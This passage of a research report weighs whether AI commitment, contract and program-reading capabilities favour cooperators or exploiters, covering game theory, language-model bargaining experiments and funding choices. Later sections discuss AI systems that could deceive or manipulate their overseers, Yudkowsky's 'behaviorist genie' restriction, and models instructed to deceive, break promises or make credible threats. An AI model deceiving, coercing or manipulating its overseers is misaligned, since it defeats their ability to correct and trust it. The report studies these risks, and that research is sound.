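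The assumption that drivers are cautious matters a good deal, because a driver who expects the other to yield would do better by driving on. Mutual yielding therefore isn't an equilibrium of a single game. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, describes an equilibrium in which both players randomize and may crash. With the payoffs here, each driver in this equilibrium yields a third of the time, they crash in 44% of meetings, and each averages a payoff of 1.67.

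Compared with that baseline, a commitment by only one driver prevents crashes, but the driver who yields gets 1 instead of 1.67. If both can commit and each goes first equally often, they average 3(1 − c), where c is the share of meetings in which they both commit and crash. This average is above 1.67 as long as c is below 44%, but any crashes leave it below the cautious baseline of 3.

### Programs that read each other

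If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma commit to cooperate exactly when the other does, their commitments alone don't determine what happens, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy them.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way around this called program equilibrium. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other's code before choosing a move. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

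The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use it to illustrate the idea in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Two copies get 3 each, and a player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most 1. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because nobody can get more than 1 against a program that always defects.

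CliqueBot is brittle, since it would defect against a program that did the same thing but used a different variable name. Critch and colleagues (2022) studied a sturdier program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Duclaux and colleagues explain that when two copies meet, both find a proof and cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof about the other's proof. Nobody can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

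Programs can enforce unequal terms just as reliably. Suppose program A cooperates with program B 40% of the time and defects against everything else, while B always cooperates with A and defects against everything else. The player who submitted A gets 4.2, and the player who submitted B gets 1.2. If only one of them switched programs, that player would get at most 1, so this is also a program equilibrium.

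*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) proves that in two-player games, conditional commitments can support any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player can guarantee itself 1, so the possible outcomes include 3 each, the 4.2 and 1.2 split, and mutual defection. Making the commitments voluntary doesn't narrow this range, because the model already lets each player choose to play without one. The theorem gives good reason to think that commitment makes cooperation possible, but no reason to expect that the terms will be fair.

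A crash in Chicken is not among the outcomes the theorem allows, because either driver can guarantee itself 1 by yielding. Committed drivers crash when each binds itself to its part in a different equilibrium, for example when each chooses the one in which it gets 5.

Most of this work assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends it to private information by adding a device that lets agents reveal what they know only if certain conditions are met. The paper proves that, under some assumptions, agents can then reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. This is relevant to the reading based on failed bargains because private information is one of the main reasons bargains fail.

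All these results depend on programs being able to interpret one another's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes "significant practical hurdles" to standard program equilibrium and proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code.

### The verdicts

To compare the readings, suppose cooperators use the equal rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the conditional yielding rule in Chicken, while exploiters use the 40% rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma and commit unconditionally to driving on in Chicken. Under one-sided adoption, only one party to a meeting can commit. Under general adoption, everyone commits at the same time and half of all agents are cooperators.

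Two cooperators who meet under general adoption get 3 each in either game. All other pairs fail to reach a deal, because the equal rule requires a guarantee of full cooperation that the 40% rule doesn't give. The two players then defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and crash in Chicken.

The table compares each case to a baseline in which no one adopts the capability. In Chicken, the baseline drivers are cautious. Where the table lists two gains, the first is for the cooperators (or the cooperative rule). For one-sided adoption, each figure is what a party gains when only it can commit.

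| Game and adoption | Reading | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Fewer failed bargains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one-sided | Agent or action | Pass (+2) | Fail (+2 against +3.2) | Pass (100% to 0%) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, general | Agent or action | Pass (+1) | Pass (+1 against 0) | Pass (100% to 75%) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, general, after exploiters switch to the equal rule | Agent | Pass (+2) | Tie (+2 against +2) | Pass (100% to 0%) |
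| Prisoner's Dilemma, general, after exploiters switch to the equal rule | Action | Pass (+2) | Pass (+2 against 0) | Pass (100% to 0%) |
| Chicken, one-sided | Agent or action | No change | Fail (0 against +2) | No change (0%) |
| Chicken, general | Agent or action | Fail (−1.5) | Pass (−1.5 against −3) | Fail (0% to 75%) |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the relative verdict under one-sided adoption is the opposite of the verdict under general adoption, because the 40% rule works only on a partner who is still free to adapt to it. It earns nothing against a partner already bound to reject unequal terms. Suppose a share s of partners have committed to the equal rule and the rest can't commit. The equal rule gains 2 with every partner, while the 40% rule gains 3.2 only with those who can't commit, for an average of 3.2(1 − s). The equal rule does better once s is above 37.5%, so the first cooperators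 to adopt it also protect those who come later.

The agent and action readings agree as long as each type keeps to its own rule. But an exploiter that earns nothing with the 40% rule has a reason to switch to the equal rule. Once all exploiters have switched, each agent gains 2, and an exploiter that went back to the 40% rule would gain nothing. Commitment then clearly favors cooperation on the action reading, but it favors neither type on the agent reading, because exploiters profit from dealing fairly as much as cooperators do.

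In Chicken, cooperators pass the relative test under general adoption because they crash only into exploiters, while exploiters crash into everyone. Cooperators are still worse off than before. An agent that declined to commit would do better than both by yielding to everyone. It would get 3 from cooperators and 1 from exploiters, an average loss of only 1.

The absolute and failure verdicts differ between the games because the outcomes without commitment differ. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma were going to defect anyway, so a clash of commitments leaves them no worse off. Cautious drivers in Chicken were already getting 3 each, so they had a lot to lose from a clash. When only the exploiter can commit, the cooperator gains 0.2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma but loses 2 in Chicken.

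### Commitment races

If agents commit one after the other, whoever goes first can set the terms. Suppose both parties to a Prisoner's Dilemma can commit, and each goes first in half of their meetings. The cooperator averages (3 + 1.2) / 2 = 2.1, a gain of 1.1, and the exploiter averages (3 + 4.2) / 2 = 3.6, a gain of 2.6. General adoption now favors exploiters by the relative test. Even a cooperator that always went first would only match the exploiter's gain, because its rule divides the gains equally.

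Exploiters therefore have a strong reason to commit quickly, and so do cooperators who want to avoid bad terms. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the result a commitment race. AI agents, or the people overseeing them, may want to commit to carrying out a threat as soon as possible to improve their bargaining position. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, moving first can mean adopting a policy that doesn't depend on strategic information about the other agent. This makes a race dangerous because two agents that both commit this way may clash.

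Transparency can help prevent binding commitments or encourage them. A country that watches a rival closely is likely to notice if it starts building a doomsday device, and can react before the device makes a threat credible. But a driver playing chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk leaves open when each effect is stronger. Timing probably matters most. Clashes are less likely if each side can see the other's commitment before making its own, but a committer gains if the other side finds out when it is too late to do anything except yield.

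The agenda also notes that human societies seem to have gained a great deal from commitments such as legally enforceable contracts, but that the law enforces only some commitments. For example, it typically doesn't let someone who makes a threat arrange to be jailed for failing to carry it out. The historical benefits of contracts are therefore weak evidence about agents that could bind themselves to anything.

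### Are contracts biased towards cooperation?

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that multilateral commitments may favor cooperation more than unilateral ones, and a simple argument supports them. Each party can refuse to sign, so a contract has to leave everyone at least as well off as they would be without it. Cautious drivers in Chicken get 3 each, and neither would sign a contract that gave them 1. The need for consent therefore prevents the transfer that a driver can achieve by throwing out the steering wheel.

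A contract can also do things that separate promises can't. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 3. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 from mutual defection, where the payments cancel. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

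If only one player made that promise, that player would have to cooperate, and the other could defect and take 5. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) cites Jackson and Wilkie's (2005) more general result that payments players can promise unilaterally won't achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some later designs therefore require players to accept a contract before it takes effect.

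The main objection is that a party with more bargaining power can dictate the contract. Requiring consent guarantees only that the weaker party does no worse than it would with no deal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player with no better alternative would sign a contract that gave it 1.2 and the other player 4.2, just as it would comply with the 40% rule.

The protection is even weaker if the stronger party can make unilateral commitments before anyone signs. Suppose a driver in Chicken throws out the wheel and will install a new one only if the other driver signs a contract. The other driver now gets 1 instead of 3 by refusing, so it would accept a contract that gave it 1.2 and the committed driver 4.8. Like other threats that move the disagreement point, this one leads to a contract that both parties freely prefer to the alternative.

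So the suggestion seems right where agents can make binding contracts but not binding threats, which is roughly the situation courts try to create. It is doubtful where they can make both. Even a contract on equal terms protects only the people who sign it, and the sellers in a cartel would all willingly sign one that harms buyers.

### What AI agents do with contracts

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the stronger party dictates terms. In its game, two agents cross a board of colored squares and give up a chip of the matching color for each step. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. Each player starts with no chips of the other's color, so on many boards at least one needs the other's help.

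The agents could promise to pay for some of each other's steps, but without a contract nothing enforced those promises. Six language models, each playing against a copy of itself, broke them 32% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

Contracts that listed specific squares and that the game enforced automatically raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player could reach the goal alone, the weaker player's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's didn't change significantly. The objection implies the opposite. In 49% of these contracts, both players had to cover the same number of squares.

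The results gave the objection more support when contracts transferred points instead. On the same unequal boards, 39% of these contracts gave points to only one player, rising to 74% for the two Qwen models. When the stronger player made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to exploit their advantage in the other contracts because they would have had to plan a route and negotiate terms at the same time. If so, more capable agents might exploit that advantage.

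On boards where each player needed the other, contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract. Both players reached the goal in 46% of games with these contracts, 61% with no contract, and 79% with an automatically enforced contract. The written agreement usually didn't cover everything the players needed, but they often cited it as a reason to refuse further trades. A commitment device can therefore cause bargaining failures even when nobody uses it to threaten.

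Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with other ways to support cooperation. Their agents played four social dilemmas. The scores below are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Under mediation, agents could let a trusted third party choose their move, knowing in advance how it would choose. Under contracts, they proposed and voted on payments that depended on what each player did. The average covers all six models in the study.

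| Mechanism | Average of six models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.14 |

Contracts produced the highest average but also a much larger gap between these two models. Claude gained 0.45 from contracts and Gemini gained 1.01, while mediation helped both about equally. Gemini could score above 1 because contracts move points between players, whereas a mediator can only choose among the game's ordinary outcomes. The lopsided contracts in Wyse and colleagues' experiment also transferred points. Side payments may thus help agents reach a deal but also make it easier for one of them to take most of the gains.

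Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. If Claude counts as the cooperator, contracts pass the absolute test and fail the relative one. But the label fits loosely, because every model had instructions to maximize its own points. Claude's score under contracts also has a wide margin of error. The gap shrank in a simulation where models that earned more became more common, with Claude scoring 0.80 and Gemini 1.00 against the final population.

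Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, come closer to testing types of agent. They first checked whether language models could read strategies written as code. The best model, o4-mini, correctly predicted in 88% of cases whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated, even after the researchers removed the comments and masked the class names.

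They then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other and play on their behalf. All the agents tried to maximize their payoffs, but some had instructions to avoid deception and exploitation, some to deceive where it helped, and some no further instructions. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the others. In a simulated population playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mixture. In the Coin Game, the agents without further instructions always took over.

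The same ability to submit readable code therefore favored different types in different games. But the agents' programs inspected their opponents' code mostly at the start. Later versions relied more on the history of play, so the results may reflect ordinary reciprocity as much as commitment.

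## Which version of the test suits which decision?

The ability to make commitments passes some versions of the test and fails others, so anyone acting on a verdict needs to know which version fits their decision. The right version depends mostly on what they can change. A research funder can make a capability arrive sooner but has little control over who uses it. The operator of a marketplace for AI agents can't stop anyone from inventing a capability, but can decide what sellers may do with it.

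| Who decides | What to compare | Baseline | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funder | Agents or acts, depending on the project | The same capability arriving later | Gains over the time saved |
| Developer releasing a tool | Agents likely to adopt it first | The tool stays unreleased | Early users' gains and other people's losses |
| Marketplace operator | Acts | The marketplace under its present rules | What a breach pays after penalties |
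| Evaluator | Named uses of the capability | The previous model | Success at each use |

### Funders and developers

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects, either of which would succeed immediately (the numbers here and in later examples are invented). Better negotiating agents would move the gap between cooperators and exploiters by 8 points a month in cooperators' favor, and a shared reputation protocol would move it by 2 points a month in the same direction. Without the funder, companies would build the agents within six months because customers will pay for them, but nobody would build the protocol for four years.

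The grant for the protocol is worth 96 points and the grant for the agents 48, because the first brings the protocol forward by 48 months and the second brings the agents forward by only six. The agents look four times as good as the protocol only when each is compared with a world that never gets either. The comparison between the grants depends on a forecast of what other people will do. If companies needed a year to build the agents, the two grants would be worth the same.

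A developer with a finished tool has more influence over who uses it. Suppose each honest early user adds 2 to total welfare and each dishonest one subtracts 6. If the developer releases the tool to everyone and 30 of the first 100 users are dishonest, the total effect is 140 − 180 = −40. Identity checks that turn away 20 of the dishonest users and 7 of the honest ones would change the total to 126 − 60 = +66 without any change to the tool.

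The developer should therefore apply the agent reading to the people who will actually use the model first, who may differ a good deal from the general population. This is less useful for a model that anyone can download, since the developer can't choose its users.

### Marketplace operators and evaluators

The action reading usually suits a marketplace operator better, because the operator sees what agents do but knows little about their dispositions. The operator can ban a seller for breaking promises, but the seller may return under a new name. Under the action reading, the operator asks how a capability changes the reward for a breach.

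Suppose a seller gains 4 more by taking the money and not delivering than by delivering, and the operator catches 40% of such cheating. A penalty of 10 cancels the gain on average, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. If a new capability raises the gain to 6, the penalty has to rise to 15. If the same capability also helps the operator catch 60% of cheating, a penalty of 10 is enough again. So an operator might accept a capability that makes cheating more profitable if it also makes cheating easier to detect. The calculation fails for sellers that can disappear without paying the penalty, unless the operator holds a deposit.

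An evaluator typically has a model to test rather than a population to observe, so it can measure how much better a new model is at particular uses but not what cooperators and exploiters gain. Suppose the new model reaches a fair deal in 75% of test negotiations, up from 60%, and deceives its partner in 50% of attempts, up from 40%. The cooperative use has improved by 15 points and the exploitative one by 10, so the new model appears to favor cooperators. If the evaluator adds a blackmail task on which success rises from 20% to 50%, the average improvement in exploitative uses becomes 20 points, and the same model appears to favor exploiters.

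An evaluator should therefore name the uses it counts, publish each result separately, and make sure the model is trying. A model that refuses to blackmail will score zero on a blackmail task. That score is evidence about its propensity, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do if someone removed its tendency to refuse.

The choice of tasks can also affect which skills developers improve. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a good benchmark can motivate research by giving developers a target. If so, an evaluator who publishes a popular test of negotiating skill also speeds up the development of that skill, and should think about timing as a funder does.

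### Making a claim checkable

"This capability favors cooperators" is too vague to test. A testable version has this form: compared with *the baseline*, *the capability* raises *the measure* more for *cooperators or cooperative acts* than for *exploiters or exploitative acts*, in *a population*, across *a set of situations*. Here is one way to complete it for an imaginary online marketplace.

| Part of the claim | Example |
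|---|---|
| Capability | Writing contracts that the marketplace enforces automatically |
| Who is compared | Sellers that kept at least 95% of their promises last year, and sellers that kept fewer than 80% |
| Baseline | The same marketplace, where agents can make promises but nothing enforces them |
| Measure | Average change in profit per negotiation, with buyers' gains or losses reported separately |
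| Population | 10,000 selling agents, 80% of them in the reliable group and 10% in the unreliable one, all able to use the contracts |
| Situations | Sales under $500 over six months, weighted by how often each kind occurs |

The operator could check this claim by switching the contracts on in randomly chosen product categories and leaving them off in the rest. The claim is true of that marketplace if the contracts raise reliable sellers' profits more than unreliable sellers', for example by $1.20 per negotiation compared with $0.70. Giving the contracts to a random half of the sellers in every category would instead test a claim about partial adoption.

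The operator has to sort the sellers using records from before the trial, because the contracts may change how the sellers behave. As with the earlier contract tool, unreliable sellers might gain the most because they start to deal honestly, so the operator should probably also report the number of broken promises. The remaining 10% of sellers belong to neither group, and a different cutoff could move some of them into one.

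Even a clear result would not cover million-dollar sales, where a seller has more to gain from one large fraud than from years of reliable trade.

### Does the comparison add anything to welfare?

If a capability makes people better off overall, it may be hard to see why it matters whether cooperators gained more than exploiters. A capability can also favor cooperators while making everyone worse off, if cooperators lose less than exploiters do.

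Some of the field's proposals use a plain welfare test, including the one Clifton and Martin presented in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) series. *Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions* presents a basic model for deciding where extra resources should go. It uses the expected value of the future to compare work that makes AGI systems more likely to share our values with work that increases collaboration or reduces costly conflict.

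A little algebra shows what the comparison between cooperators and exploiters leaves out. Let r be the share of cooperators, and let D be the amount by which their average gain exceeds the exploiters'. If the capability affects nobody else, the average gain across the whole population is

r × G(cooperators) + (1 − r) × G(exploiters) = G(exploiters) + rD.

If 80% of agents are cooperators and they gain 1 more than exploiters (D = 1), the average gain is 0.8 plus whatever exploiters gain. This is positive if exploiters lose less than 0.8, but we can't tell from D alone whether they do. The average can also rise when D is negative, meaning exploiters gain more than cooperators. If outsiders are affected, their gains and losses have to be added separately.

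Whether a capability helps cooperators more than exploiters can be easier to judge than its total effect. Suppose cooperators gain 3 + x from a capability and exploiters gain 1 + x, where x is an effect on everyone that could be anywhere from −5 to +5. Cooperators gain 2 more than exploiters whatever x is, but the average effect could be good or very bad. Hardware that verifies observations might be a real case. It fairly clearly helps honest claims more than false ones, but it is much less clear what widespread surveillance by such hardware would do to a society.

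This reply is only half convincing, because a decision-maker may need to know x, the general effect. It is more convincing when x will happen whatever a funder does, for example because other companies are about to cause it. The funder can then influence only the difference, so judging the difference is enough.

The other reply concerns which agents flourish later. Dafoe argued on 80,000 Hours that when one group gains an advantage from a technology, competition eventually forces other groups to adopt it or lose their resources to that group. If agents compete in a similar way, a capability that favors exploiters could lead to more exploiters over time.

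Suppose agents earn something only when they meet a cooperator. With capability A, a cooperator earns 4 from such a meeting and an exploiter earns 5. With capability B, a cooperator earns 3.5 and an exploiter earns 3. Half the agents are cooperators at first, and each type's numbers change after each period in proportion to its earnings.

| Period | Cooperators with A | Average payoff with A | Cooperators with B | Average payoff with B |
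|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.25 | 50% | 1.63 |
| 3 | 39% | 1.80 | 58% | 1.90 |
| 5 | 29% | 1.37 | 65% | 2.16 |

Capability A is better for the population at first, but B is better from the third period on, and by the end of the fifth its total welfare is higher too. Someone who measured only the immediate effect on welfare would choose A, even though B is the capability that favors cooperators.

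A welfare test with a long enough horizon would also choose B, so in principle the comparison adds nothing. But nobody can forecast total welfare over a long period, and an early difference between the two types may be the best available clue to it. The clue is useless if the more successful type doesn't grow, for example because a fixed number of companies run all the agents and copy them for their own reasons.

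Favoring cooperators is also risky when they cooperate only with each other. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, raised the example of factory farming, where humans have become much better at working together and animals, which can't bargain with us, have suffered as a result. Dafoe thought this might be a warning for humans, because if AI systems cooperate much better with each other than with people, people may be left behind as trading partners and decision-makers.

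It seems best to consider everyone's welfare first, including outsiders', and then to use the comparison between cooperators and exploiters to choose between capabilities whose total effects look similar or are too uncertain to rank.

### Should cooperative skill come early?

Researchers disagree about whether to advance cooperative skill at all, and much of the disagreement isn't about cooperators and exploiters. The value of developing the skill sooner is roughly the time gained multiplied by the benefit of having it during that time. By Dafoe's account, he disagrees with the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman about how much time early investment would gain, and with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about whether the benefit is positive.

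Dafoe expects almost any approach to building AI to produce some cooperative skill as a by-product, but he bets that extra investment now will make AI systems more skilled at cooperation by the time they are powerful. He would rather AI become good at cooperation while it is still fairly weak at physics or materials science than become superhuman at materials science while it is still an amateur at cooperation. His reason is that rapid technical progress will disrupt societies faster than they can adapt, and they will need to be able to cooperate to cope.

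Suppose clashes between powerful AI agents begin in year 5 and do 10 units of damage a year until the agents learn to avoid them. If the agents would have learned by year 4 anyway, research that moves that date to year 2 prevents no damage. If they would have learned in year 8, research that moves the date to year 6 prevents 20 units. But if that research also makes powerful agents arrive two years sooner, the clashes begin in year 3 and still last three years. Dafoe's bet therefore depends on cooperative skill advancing relative to other capabilities, not on cooperators gaining more than exploiters.

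Dafoe reports that Yudkowsky and Soares have argued for the opposite order. On this view, AI that is brilliant at science but socially and strategically simple could still bring economic and medical advances, and it would be easier for people to manage because it couldn't outwit them. This view requires comparing AI systems with the people overseeing them. A skill that helped honest AI agents far more than dishonest ones could still fail this test if it helped either kind manipulate its overseers.

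Yudkowsky described a related idea in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. The genie is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks and can understand technology very well, but can model minds only in a restricted, approved way. This might prevent it from deceiving or manipulating its programmers, and from building models of people so detailed that the models are themselves sapient.

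The entry describes the restriction as very severe. It would rule out some obvious ways of teaching the system what people value, and most other control problems would remain. A developer would also need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human or anything that humans partly affect. Yudkowsky presented the design as one of the few open candidates for a restriction that makes AI safer without making it useless, a more cautious claim than the one Dafoe attributes to him.

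Christiano replied on Arbital that the idea was too improbable to deserve much attention yet. He said he would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He argued that if a method of control fails as soon as the AI starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way.

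Yudkowsky's doubt about usefulness looks well founded now. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing and sell them largely for their ability to deal with people, so a company that removed this ability would give up most of its product. Companies are therefore unlikely to solve the problem of manipulation this way, though his worry about it could still be right.

Dafoe attributes a third position, the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" as he calls it, to Christiano and Shulman. They agree that AGI systems need to cooperate well, but expect this skill to come as a by-product of general intelligence. In the most compelling version Dafoe has heard, which he credits to Shulman, AI systems serving different parties jointly build another AI. Each verifies that the new AI has no hidden bias towards the other side, and then they hand decisions over to it.

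If the hypothesis is right, funding cooperative skill brings it only a little sooner, and it hardly matters whether the skill favors cooperators. Dafoe gives several reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Humans can read one another because they share a biology and much of their culture, but AI systems may have stranger goals. Most people, for example, wouldn't bet a whole company on a coin toss that might double its value, while an AI system that valued every extra dollar equally could be indifferent to the bet. The skill also has to arrive in time for the hypothesis to hold. Agents could become able to do serious damage to each other some years before they could build a trustworthy arbiter.

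In the introductory essay *Cooperative AI*, Tilli also expects these capabilities to arrive anyway, but concludes that the field should encourage their beneficial side. Of these positions, hers depends most on the comparison this report is about. If no capability, or form of one, helped cooperation more than exploitation, researchers could still study the dangers, but they would have nothing to advance first.

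A commenter on Tilli's essay argues that the AI best optimized for building trust probably can't also be the best at lying, just as a character in a role-playing game has a limited number of points to divide among its traits. This may be true of traits that training builds into an agent's character, but it is less plausible for a language model that can play an honest broker in one conversation and a swindler in the next.

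### What funders ask for

The 2020 agenda by Dafoe and colleagues led to the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation, whose call for work on cooperation-relevant capabilities shows how a funder applies this debate. The foundation says it is particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that distinguish desirable uses from undesirable ones, which is close to the action reading. It also wants assessments of whether a capability helps or harms cooperation overall, which is a welfare question, and it allows applicants to answer for specific settings rather than in general.

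The Foundation also asks for rigorous arguments about whether a capability is desirable, and for research on how differences in agents' capabilities affect cooperation. It expects applicants to explain why their results should apply to more advanced agents in complex settings. It doesn't prescribe a baseline or a population, so two applicants could both meet its requirements and reach opposite conclusions about the same capability.

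One Cooperative AI Foundation grant directly addresses exploitation. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, received 639,830 Swedish kronor for a project on coercive capabilities in 2025 and 2026. According to the Foundation, she aims to develop practical ways to measure the capabilities behind coercion and to model the risks they pose at different levels. The project's premise is that some of these capabilities, such as making commitments more credible, are also essential for cooperation. The Foundation's grant list, last updated in July 2025, describes these aims but no results.

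Measuring coercion alone could show that an ability is dangerous, but not whether it favors exploiters. That would also require measuring the same ability in cooperative tasks, with the same models, and finding a common scale for comparing a prevented war with a successful threat.

Another grant, of $150,974 to Eugene Vinitsky at New York University, supports work on agents that quickly learn the norms and preferences of unfamiliar partners. The plan is to test in Welfare Diplomacy whether these agents form stable coalitions with high welfare and can withstand exploitative strategies. These tests are a good measure of whether the skill helps a cooperator, but they don't measure how much it would help a swindler, who also benefits from learning a stranger's habits quickly.

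The largest recent call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), moves away from individual capabilities. It offers grants of up to $1 million for research on large networks of AI agents with different owners. The Foundation expects to name the recipients in autumn 2026. It reasons that market forces will deal with some of the problems and the fund should address the rest, which is the right baseline for a funder.

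The call has four priorities: realistic test environments such as virtual marketplaces, the science of how agent populations behave, the infrastructure that agents rely on, and methods of oversight. Applicants don't have to show that anything favors cooperators. But the infrastructure work includes stress-testing protocols for identity, reputation and commitment, and identity protocols could change which version of the test an operator can use. If a banned seller can't return under a new name, its record becomes evidence about what kind of agent it is, and the operator can then judge agents as well as acts.
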